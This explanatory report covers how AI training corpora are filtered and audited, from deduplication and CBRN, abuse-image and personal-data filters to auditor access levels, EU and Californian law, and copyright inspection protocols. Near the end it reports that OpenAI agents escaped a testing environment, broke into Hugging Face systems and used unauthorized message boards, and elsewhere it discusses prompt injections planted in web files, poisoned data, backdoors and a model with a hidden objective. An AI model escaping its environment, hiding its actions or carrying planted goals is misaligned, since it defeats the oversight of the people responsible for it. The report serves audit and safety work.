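# Auditing AI training data and filtering dangerous or sensitive content from it

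## What is in a training corpus and why it is inspected or filtered

A developer trains a large language model by running it on an enormous collection of documents, called the training corpus, and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it predicts each next token, a word or part of a word, reasonably well. Most of the trained model's knowledge comes from this corpus. Models of DNA and proteins are trained in much the same way on biological sequences. Auditing a corpus means examining it to establish what it contains, and filtering it means removing or masking chosen content before the model trains on it. Few developers publish their corpora, so most public knowledge about auditing and filtering comes from a handful of open ones.

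### From web page to training text

The raw material usually comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies public web pages and gives the copies away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages and 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content for that month's crawl alone. The later processing of such pages is easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released the data for every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 104 crawls reaching to the end of 2024 and cut them down as follows.

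| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules | 38.7 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

The simple rules drop pages from listed spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages without English text. Next comes deduplication, in which a program computes a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that is identical for identical texts, and keeps one document per hash. Finding near-copies requires a looser comparison, usually MinHash, which groups documents that share most of their short word sequences. The last step removes 14% of the text, mostly boilerplate such as page headers and footers, but hardly changes the number of documents.

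Quality filtering then ranks what is left. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small program using collections of questions, answers and chatbot conversations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so "quality" means resemblance to a helpful answer. The score doesn't measure safety, and a clear laboratory protocol for growing a pathogen would probably rank high.

Mixing determines how much of each kind of text the model sees. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used their scores to predict which mixture would work best, and ended up with far more science and software text than the web contains. Within each topic, they discarded the worst documents and repeated the best up to seven times. The cleaned pool held 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents, and the final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens in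 the final mix came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. At most a third of the web documents that survived cleaning reached the model, while the average piece of code was included about three times, so an auditor can't infer much about a document's influence just from knowing that it was in the data.

The model is trained on fixed-length windows of text, not on whole documents one by one. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small and fully documented training run, gives the usual procedure. Documents are drawn at random according to each source's share, joined with a separator, and cut into windows of 4,096 tokens. *OPEN-1B* starts with corpora that others had already cleaned, adds three light filters, and leaves the overlap between two of its web sources in place. Reusing cleaned corpora is common, and it means that a mistake in an earlier filter carries over into the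 new training data.

Token counts for the same corpus can vary. *SwaFlow* (2026) counts 6.35 trillion tokens in the same Olmo 3 mix, a different total mainly because it splits words differently. Its team also kept some passages that the Olmo release marks for deletion, because the release did not explain how to apply the marks. Two groups can therefore train on nominally the same corpus but use slightly different text. Company corpora tend to be larger. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, reports 20.7 trillion tokens after much the same sequence of crawling, filtering and deduplication.

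All of this feeds pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning. Annealing, or midtraining, follows with a much smaller and more specialised dataset. For Olmo 3, this dataset had 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining quantity. More than half of it was synthetic, consisting of mathematics, code, questions and worked reasoning, largely generated by other models. Ettinger and colleagues kept such material out of pretraining partly because it has an outsized effect on test results, which is a good reason for auditors to give the late datasets more attention than their size suggests. The developer then trains the model on long documents, and afterwards fine-tunes it on examples of instructions and good answers, and on feedback about its own answers.

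### The content that causes concern

Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate work and serious harm. Text on how a virus spreads between mammals helps people who design vaccines, and it could help someone planning an attack. Developers worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Nobody can list all the dangerous documents in advance, and the words typical of them also occur in news stories and textbooks, so a filter has to judge what each document is about. Researchers mostly test their methods on a safer substitute for the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the knowledge needed to answer the biology questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that covers subjects close to bioweapons but is not itself dangerous. Using a substitute lets researchers publish their data and results, but it leaves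 some doubt about how well the results apply to knowledge that is actually dangerous.

Auditors generally may not look at illegal images, above all child sexual abuse material, so child-protection organisations share lists of hashes of known images, and a program compares these with the hashes of a dataset. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used this method on LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion web links to images with captions, and found many hundreds of known abuse images. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, had already filtered it for this content. It withdrew the list and later reported matching it against 16.2 million hashes and removing 2,236 links without opening any of them (LAION, 2024). Many of those links were probably dead by then. Hash matching cannot find an image that no organisation has catalogued, so Thiel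 also searched for similar pictures and had outside parties verify the new candidates.

Personal data is often a single line in an otherwise useful document. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing e-mail addresses and phone numbers with placeholders and keeping the surrounding text. Whether a detail is private also depends on where it appears. A name and an employer are unobjectionable on a conference paper but private on a bank statement. Ettinger and colleagues therefore considered whether each type of PDF was meant for the public, and removed 4.9% of the PDFs then in their pool. The programs that applied this rule checked only the first page or the first 5,000 characters, so they could miss private details further on. CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion images with captions, shows how much can slip through. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues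 (2025) found credit card and passport numbers in it, and estimated that it contains at least 136,000 pictures of résumés and at least 100 million images of real faces that the automatic blurring had missed.

A corpus may also contain text that somebody planted or selected to change how a model behaves. Planting is easy in principle, since anyone can put up a web page. Common Crawl examined 584,107 files that website owners had written for language models to read, and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are commands aimed at any model that reads the page. These probably target models browsing the web, but the crawl also brings them into the training pool. In link-based image sets, someone could swap the picture behind a link. LAION recorded the hash of every image in 2023 to prevent this, and those hashes later made the search for abuse images possible. Selection is harder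 to detect than planting, because every document may be genuine and harmless while the choice of documents, and the number of times each repeats, changes the model's behavior. Developers do this openly in the mixing step to improve coding. To find hidden selection, an auditor has to know where the documents came from and look at the corpus as a whole, because a scan of single documents will not reveal it.

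### Scores, thresholds and errors

For content that no list can capture, developers use a classifier, a program that scores how likely each document is to belong to a category. They then pick a threshold and remove every document that scores above it. Suppose a corpus has ten documents, four of which are about the forbidden subject. The classifier gives those four scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.72 and 0.41, and the six harmless ones 0.84, 0.55, 0.30, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.03.

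| Threshold | Removed | Of these, true targets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of removed documents that are true targets. Recall is the share of true targets that the filter removes. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1. It gives equal weight to removing harmless documents and missing targets, though these errors are seldom equally bad. A developer worried about weapons knowledge would accept losing two harmless documents to catch all four targets, but one building a medical model might not.

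The ten-document example also makes the classifier look more precise than it would be where targets are rare, because four in ten is a very high share of targets. If a million documents include 1,000 targets, a filter that catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other documents will remove 900 targets and 9,990 harmless documents. Its precision is then about 8%. A reported precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the targets were in the test.

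Real filters show the same trade-off. CommonPool's developers compared two face detectors and used the free one. Hong and colleagues report that it had 76% precision and 91% recall, compared with 86% and 94% for the commercial one. LAION released two cleaned versions of its dataset. For the first, it removed about 65 million images that scored above 0.95 for unsafe content and also set off a keyword filter. For the stricter version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 and removed 176 million. LAION's log also lists 92 images from Thiel's investigation that scored below 0.95. Filtering by score alone would have left them in the looser version, but Thiel supplied their hashes.

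Hash matching can also involve a threshold, when the hashes tolerate small changes to a picture. Amazon scanned its training data this way in 2025 and sent hundreds of thousands of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a company spokesperson said that Amazon deliberately chose an "over-inclusive threshold" and that a high percentage of the matches were false. Such a threshold is sensible for cleaning a corpus, where a false match removes only one picture, but much less suitable for reporting to a clearinghouse. Amazon's reports also lacked any information on where the images came from, and the center could do nothing with them. Pfefferkorn adds in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the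 press and lawmakers believed for half a year that 380,000 of these reports involved AI-generated images, when none did.

### Why remove knowledge before training

The more familiar safeguard is to train the model on an unfiltered corpus and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, however, and users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around its refusals. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, which accompanies the paper by O'Brien and colleagues, argues for filtering on the grounds that a model that never learned how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a request.

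Filtering matters more for open-weight models than for closed-weight ones. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can monitor what users ask, block some answers and fix weaknesses it finds. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, out of the developer's sight, and no one can recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the existing safeguards for such models. Their own filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on biothreat-related text, though users can still reintroduce the removed knowledge in other ways, most simply by pasting it into the prompt.

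One argument against filtering is that it takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers, whereas a closed-weight developer can relax refusals for users it trusts. EleutherAI suggests that such a developer could filter anyway and give trusted users a separate database. Another argument is that filtering is hard to correct. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, including annealing and the long-document stage, while the later training that shapes its answers took about nine. A developer who discovers a bad filter afterwards has to repeat most of the pretraining or accept the result. On balance, the alternatives for open weights seem weak enough that filtering deserves serious testing, while for closed weights it is one layer of protection among several.

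### Inspecting and removing

Anyone responsible for a corpus has to both inspect and filter it, and each task depends on the other. Inspection is needed before filtering, to establish what the unwanted content looks like, and again afterwards, to find what the filter missed. LAION's filters looked adequate until Thiel checked the filtered dataset. Inspection also relies on filtering tools, because no one can read billions of documents, and an auditor who uses the developer's classifier will tend to miss whatever the developer missed.

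The auditor also needs the discarded documents to check whether the filter removed material it should have kept (poor precision). The cleaned corpus can only show whether the filter missed material it should have removed (poor recall). Outsiders rarely get access to either set. In 2025, EleutherAI found that some developers reported filtering for safety, but none described their methods or said how much they had removed.

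## What an auditor would need to see

An auditor who has both the final corpus and the discarded documents may still have no record of where each document came from or how often it was used in training. What else the auditor needs depends on the question they are trying to answer, and four questions cover most of what outsiders want to know.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it | What stays open |
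|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous material present? | Source list; search access to the final corpus, including annealing and fine-tuning data; mixing weights | Whether the model learned it |
| Did the filter remove what the developer says? | Processing code; the classifier and its threshold; samples of removed documents and of those just under the threshold; results from paired models | Dangerous text that the classifier scores very low |
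| Did anyone plant or select material to change the model? | Origin and collection date of each document; mixing weights; later-stage data; training logs | Planted text that looks ordinary and comes from an ordinary source |
| Is there personal or illegal material? | Source list; hash-matching records; the detectors' error rates; samples of redacted and untouched text | Images nobody has catalogued; private details the detectors don't cover |

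### The evidence behind each answer

The source list names the crawls, archives, purchased datasets and synthetic text in the corpus. It is short and probably the best place to begin, since an auditor who finds an archive of virology papers on it knows where to search first. Mixing weights show how much the model trained on each source. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives these figures for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The corpus holds 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, but the model trained on 23.8 trillion because the developer repeated some sources. Tokens in the science and engineering category appeared 2.11 times on average, and tokens from multilingual web pages 0.71 times. At those rates, the model would train on a laboratory protocol filed under science about three times as often as on the same protocol on a multilingual web page.

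Processing code shows details that a written description leaves unclear. O'Brien and colleagues document their biology filter unusually well, but their description is ambiguous about documents with exactly two words from their keyword list. They write that they check each document for two or more listed words, then in the next sentence exempt documents that do not contain "more than two". They published their filtering code, so a reader can check which rule it applies.

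An auditor who has the classifier and its threshold can rerun the filter, but needs samples from both sides of the threshold to judge the filter's errors. Suppose the auditor reads a random sample from each of three groups of documents and finds the following.

| Group | Documents | Dangerous share of the sample | Estimated dangerous documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1 million | 90% | 900,000 |
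| Kept, just under the threshold | 3 million | 10% | 300,000 |
| Kept, far below the threshold | 100 million | 0.3% | 300,000 |

The filter's precision is 90%, and its recall is 60%, because it caught 900,000 of the 1.5 million dangerous documents. An auditor who skipped the lowest group would have put recall at 75%. That group is also the hardest to measure. A share of 0.3% means three dangerous documents in a sample of 1,000, and because of sampling error, that result is compatible with anything from about 60,000 to 880,000 dangerous documents in the group. Recall could then be anywhere between 43% and 71%, even if the other two estimates were exact. Sampling just under the threshold finds mistakes efficiently, but an auditor also needs a large sample from further down, because a classifier trained on English might have given low scores to dangerous text in other languages.

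Filters can also differ between training stages. For one of their models, O'Brien and colleagues used only a keyword list to filter the pretraining data. For the annealing data, they also ran a classifier on the flagged documents and kept many of them. They removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 4.96% of the annealing documents, although flagged documents were slightly more common in the annealing data. They varied the filters deliberately as an experiment, but an auditor who had seen only the pretraining filter would have misjudged how strict the whole process was.

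Training logs record which files the run read and in what order. Interruptions can complicate this record, because a faulty restart could in principle skip or repeat data. Reflection AI's pretraining run went through 103 recoveries in about 22 days. Because the developer keeps the logs, a suspicious auditor would also want proof that the run used the same data the auditor was shown.

A document's date, as well as its origin, helps an auditor identify planted material. Four hundred similar pages that appeared in the same week on newly registered sites would be worth investigating. For illegal images, the auditor mostly has to rely on records of someone else's check, and should ask which hash list the developer used, how old it was, and how many files the scanning program could not open.

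Evidence about the corpus does not show what the model knows. A filter might remove 95% of the documents on a subject, and the model might still learn most of the subject from the remaining 5%. To test for this, an auditor would need paired models that differ only in whether the developer filtered their training data.

### Kinds of auditor access

Most discussion of auditor access has concerned the model more than its data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms that later work uses. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the weights and internal calculations, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. The paper also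 introduces the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, documentation, internal test results and training data.

An auditor can have any amount of outside-the-box access alongside any level of access to the model. In Casper and colleagues' list of techniques, white-box access permits every kind of attack and interpretation they discuss but no evaluation of the data. They give three main reasons for auditors to examine the data: to find harmful or illegal content (as Thiel did), to investigate whether someone has poisoned the corpus, and to trace a fault in the model back to a decision by the developer. When they wrote, the known external audits of leading systems had involved black-box access and little outside-the-box information beyond model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with a model.

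Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues are less convinced that the data helps. In *Auditing AI*, they divide access into the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model. They ask whether an auditor could use the training data to check that a system meets a given standard, and answer "In short, no." For example, the same hiring records can produce a discriminatory model or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses them, so an auditor can only tell which from the trained model. They acknowledge that the data shows how much care a developer took, and suggest requiring developers to disclose and justify how they acquired and cleaned it.

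The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. Cen and colleagues are right about claims about a model's behaviour. A claim that a corpus contains no abuse images, or that a filter removed a certain share of them, is about the data, and tests of the trained model can't confirm it. Checking claims about removed knowledge requires both kinds of access. If a model fails to answer a question about pathogens, a black-box auditor can't easily tell whether it never learned the answer or has learned to refuse. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can reveal dormant abilities, so it is a useful check on a developer's claim that filtering worked.

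Two proposals from January 2026 turn these ideas into levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data |
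|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; subjects covered in fine-tuning |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Same as AL1 |
| AL3 | White-box | Detailed breakdown of contents; how the developer selected and filtered the data |
| AAL-1 | Black-box, plus some output scores | Company statements about training |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box | Subsets of the training data |
| AAL-3 | White-box | The training data |
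| AAL-4 | White-box | Power to inspect the data, with tamper-evident records |

Charnock and colleagues also grade what a developer might disclose about its data, separately from the three levels. The middle grade is the most interesting for judging a filter because it includes an estimate of how much dual-use material got past it. AL2 otherwise represents "substantial" information, but it omits this estimate and requires nothing on training data beyond AL1. This is because they based AL2 on the best existing practice, and no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. Their top grade adds controlled searches of the dataset but doesn't list samples of removed documents.

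In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They estimated very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. At AAL-2, auditors assume that the parts they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. These are large assumptions for a corpus, because a developer that chooses the subset can leave out material it doesn't want to discuss. The auditor should therefore draw the sample, or at least set the rule for drawing it.

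The meaning of "white-box access" has also shifted, which could cause trouble in a contract. Brundage and colleagues' glossary includes training data in the term and cites Casper and colleagues, who had excluded it. An auditor promised "white-box access" should find out whether the developer's definition covers training data.

Recent practice falls well short of the upper levels. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. A review of training data under the same terms would be close to useless.

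### Trading one kind of access for another

If developers resist giving access, auditors might make up for it with more testing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far testing can substitute for access. "Data" here means the number of queries an auditor can make to the model, and the study does not involve training data. "Compute" means the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor is allowed to see and produces a verdict.

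Researchers trained probes at many combinations of access, queries and probe size, running each combination 64 times. They then drew lines connecting the combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a line connects "deep access, few queries" with "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can swap one for the other without losing performance. If adding more of a resource never moves the auditor to a better line, that resource is not worth bargaining for. The researchers applied the method to three tasks.

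- **Fairness.** The probe estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups, using 1,650 small classifiers built for the purpose. With all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs.
- **Manipulation.** The developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the swap was hard to notice. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Adding the raw score and the three hidden layers raised the average by roughly 0.19.
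- **Lies.** The probe judged whether replies from four open-weight language models were lies. On the same scale, 3,000 transcripts without any internals gave 0.90, and 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. Having both gave 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing.

For some tasks, then, more data can make up for less access, but how much data it takes varies a great deal and depends on the test matching the real problem. With full access and the most transcripts, the lie detector averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, and in some cases more access or more transcripts made it worse. Charnock and colleagues argued that different aspects of access generally can't replace one another. For example, they expect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, to be very hard to find with black-box access, even for an auditor who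 has the full dataset. The manipulation result fits that view better than the fairness result does.

Goyal and colleagues tested access to the model and left access to training data for future work. Their results therefore can't show that enough queries would make access to the corpus unnecessary. One could extend the method by training models on corpora that contain deliberately planted material, giving auditors different shares of each corpus, and measuring how often they find the material. This would be expensive for large models because each corpus needs its own training run.

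An experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), came closer to the question. In this auditing game, teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model through an interface did not. This is decent evidence that access to both helps auditors find something planted, but weaker evidence for the value of training data in particular. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one team with the data and ordinary query access, and another with only the weights. A handful of teams and one planted objective are also a small basis for a general rule.

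### What developers publish about their filters

Outsiders without special access depend on the reports that developers publish with their models. Developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic reported safety filtering in 2025 without describing it. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them gave precise details of how they had evaluated its success either. Readers of those reports could not compare the filters or judge whether any of them worked.

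Reflection AI's report on Beam, from November 2026, still fits that description, although it is generous with detail on other parts of the data. For its web data, the company started with 245 billion pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. It reports that a standard set of quality rules would have thrown away 80–88% of the tokens in its selected technical web data. It even defines a measure of how efficiently a quality filter works:

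efficiency = (average quality of what the filter keeps − average quality of the whole pool) ÷ share of tokens removed

Reflection AI scores its quality filters by how much quality they gain per token removed, with random removal scoring zero on average. It reports no comparable measure for safety filtering, which it describes in a single paragraph. It removed duplicates, filtered out sexual and similar content, and removed or redacted personal data, but it gives no amounts, thresholds or error rates. An auditor could not tell whether the personal-data filter caught 99% of phone numbers or half of them.

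Reflection AI's introduction says this work "filtered harmful content and PII" (personally identifiable information), and "harmful content" could be taken to include weapons knowledge. The safety passage mentions no filter for it and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to the future, which suggests that there wasn't one. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models. SecureBio reports that the median expert biologist scores below 31% on the same test. Reflection AI nonetheless rates the model's effect on biological risk as limited, because it judges Beam against comparable open-weight models already available. That comparison may be a fair basis for the release decision, but an auditor can't use it to assess the filter.

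Beam is a single case, so it can't show what other developers put in their 2026 model and system cards. But Charnock and colleagues found that no frontier company had gone beyond the lowest level on training data, which suggests a similar pattern, at least for the start of the year.

Charnock and colleagues warn that a full account of how a developer selects its data could help competitors copy it and attackers exploit weaknesses. This is a reasonable case for withholding the exact keyword list or the classifier itself, but not the share of documents removed or the filter's measured precision and recall, which would help a competitor very little.

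O'Brien and colleagues show that much fuller disclosure is practical, at least for a research group with no product to sell. They describe how they built the keyword list and classifier, give the share of documents removed at each stage, and report how the filtered models performed against an unfiltered one. As a precaution, they did not release their dataset of filtered pretraining data. This probably hinders an auditor little, because the starting corpus and the filtering code are public and the auditor could run the filter again. An auditor can't do that with a private corpus. Publishing the removed documents would defeat the purpose of the filter, because they are a ready-made collection of the most dangerous text the developer could find. An auditor can therefore see them only if the developer arranges controlled access.

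## How access to training data is granted

A developer's obligation to give access to training data depends on who is asking. As of December 2026, anyone should be able to read a short public summary of a large model's training data. European authorities can demand more detail, and a developer's opponents in American lawsuits can sometimes search the data itself. Independent safety researchers have no comparable right and mostly depend on developers inviting them.

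### What the law provides

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which sets separate duties for general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots) and for high-risk systems (such as software that screens job applicants).

| Who | What they can obtain | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Summary of training content | AI Act, Article 53 | Applies to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and to older ones from August 2027 |
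| Anyone | Summary of datasets | California's AB 2013 | In force since January 2026; under challenge in court |
| EU AI Office and national authorities | Technical documentation, on request | AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Same dates as the public summary |
| European Commission | Further information; access to the model | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| National market surveillance authorities | Training, validation and test datasets of high-risk systems | AI Act, Article 74 | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

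For the public summary, developers fill in a template that the Commission published in July 2025. They name the main public datasets, describe any licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the web domains they scraped most heavily (the top 10% by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies). They give the corpus size only in wide bands. One band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which would cover both the Olmo 3 mix and a corpus a thousand times smaller. They also describe, in general terms, their measures against illegal content. Most text that could help someone build a biological weapon is legal, so a developer can complete the form without mentioning whether it filtered out weapons knowledge.

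The technical documentation is closer to what an auditor needs. It covers where the data came from and how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered it. However, only the authorities see it. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare it unless the model falls into the Act's "systemic risk" category, which is meant for the most capable models. This exemption is awkward because filtering matters most for models that anyone can download.

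The Commission can also ask for any additional information it needs to assess compliance, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The article on evaluations mentions access to the model and its source code but not to the training data. To request that data, the Commission would probably have to rely on its general power to ask for information, and a developer could dispute whether the Commission needed it.

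Article 74 is much clearer. It gives national authorities full access to the datasets used to develop a high-risk system, remotely if appropriate, as far as their tasks require. But it applies to systems such as hiring software, and an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, so authorities have little to use this power on yet. An authority may also have to keep what it learns confidential, because Article 78, which Cen and Alur quote in *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but the AI Act has no equivalent requirement for training data.

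California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners, the rough number of data points, whether the data contains personal information, and any cleaning or processing, along with its purpose. A safety filter would count as processing, though one vague sentence about it might satisfy the requirement. The AI company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

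Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, list several reasons for developers to resist giving access to their training data: they could lose a competitive advantage, face lawsuits over how they collected the data, or breach privacy or agreements with data owners. They thought governments were highly unlikely to mandate public access to training data. They have been right so far, as both the European and Californian laws require only summaries.

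The US has no federal law of this kind. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Banking offers a precedent. In NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, one commenter pointed to the teams that the New York Federal Reserve keeps inside major banks. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Embedded evaluators would still need an explicit right to search the corpus and the removed documents, because working inside the company does not guarantee access to either.

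### Inspection in copyright lawsuits

Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, has given outsiders more access to training data than any of the statutes above. OpenAI first let outsiders view its training data in a lawsuit by Sarah Silverman and other authors, Futurism reported. The two sides agreed on a secure room and a computer cut off from all networks, and a magistrate judge adopted their protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

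Two later protocols describe the arrangements in detail. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) covers data held by Microsoft in the New York Times's case against Microsoft and OpenAI. The Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) contains terms that Anthropic and a group of authors agreed on and submitted to the judge. Under both, an inspection runs roughly as follows.

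1. The inspectors give five days' notice, sign a non-disclosure agreement and show photo identification. The company receives their names in advance and logs when they enter and leave.
2. They work in a secure room on the company's computer, without phones, cameras or drives. The company may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.
3. They search the data with the tools provided. Anthropic agreed to supply a directory of the training data, the programming language Python and four standard packages for it. Inspectors can request other software five days ahead from Anthropic, or seven from Microsoft.
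4. They may take notes but not copy any training data into them. The Microsoft order explicitly allows them to record numbers of hits, file sizes and match scores.
5. To take a passage away as evidence, they save it in a special folder with its file name, path and line numbers. Anthropic then has five business days, and Microsoft seven, to hand over a copy or object. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides.

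The Microsoft order also has two provisions that a safety auditor should copy. Microsoft must make a reasonable effort to keep the data available 24 hours a day for long searches, and must provide a nearby unmonitored room with internet access where inspectors can talk freely.

The scope of an inspection depends heavily on how "training data" is defined. The Microsoft order limits the term to data used after pretraining, because Microsoft says it took no part in the other stages. The plaintiffs reserved the right to challenge this. The security terms of an inspection can also be secret. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce* (2025), a law firm's account of another dispute, reports that a court had the parties file their security protocol under seal, so outsiders couldn't judge how restrictive it was.

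The plaintiffs in the New York Times case say their inspection of OpenAI's data went badly. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), who include the Times and the Daily News, describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down running searches. On November 14, 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of two dedicated virtual machines. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes a letter from the plaintiffs saying they had "no reason to believe" this was deliberate. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but without their names or folder structure, and the plaintiffs said they could no longer use them to find where their articles appeared in the training data. Notebookcheck reports that the legal team had spent more than 150 hours collecting this material,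 and that OpenAI disputed the plaintiffs' account.

The parties have a larger dispute over whether the plaintiffs needed to do the searching at all. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the training datasets efficiently. The News Plaintiffs now allege that OpenAI had already run several searches for their content, and that they established this only when a company witness testified for a second time in April 2026. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders can't assess how well those earlier searches would have met the plaintiffs' needs. OpenAI rejects the allegations. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), it defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on discovery.

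Auditors can draw three precautions from this case, whichever side is right. Before the inspection, the developer should state in writing which search tools it has and which searches of the data it has already run. The auditor's programs and results should have a backup that the developer's engineers can't alter. The agreement should also name someone who can settle disputes quickly. The News Plaintiffs count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings in this case, and a voluntary audit has no judge to rule on such disputes.

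Copyright inspectors also have an easier search than most safety auditors because they know exactly which articles or books to look for. An auditor looking for weapons knowledge has to find documents that nobody has listed and read far more of the surrounding text to judge them.

### An inquiry on the developer's terms

Outside investigators needed an invitation to examine the records of the 2026 Hugging Face breach. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting in California because the state's law, SB 53, covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". The investigators examined records of what OpenAI's agents had done, not a training corpus. But they faced much the same problem as a corpus auditor, because the records were enormous and private, and the developer decided which parts they saw.

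The seven agreed questions covered matters such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, the question that training data might have helped to answer. OpenAI had said publicly that as early as May, agents were using unauthorized message boards during training, but the investigators could not pursue this either.

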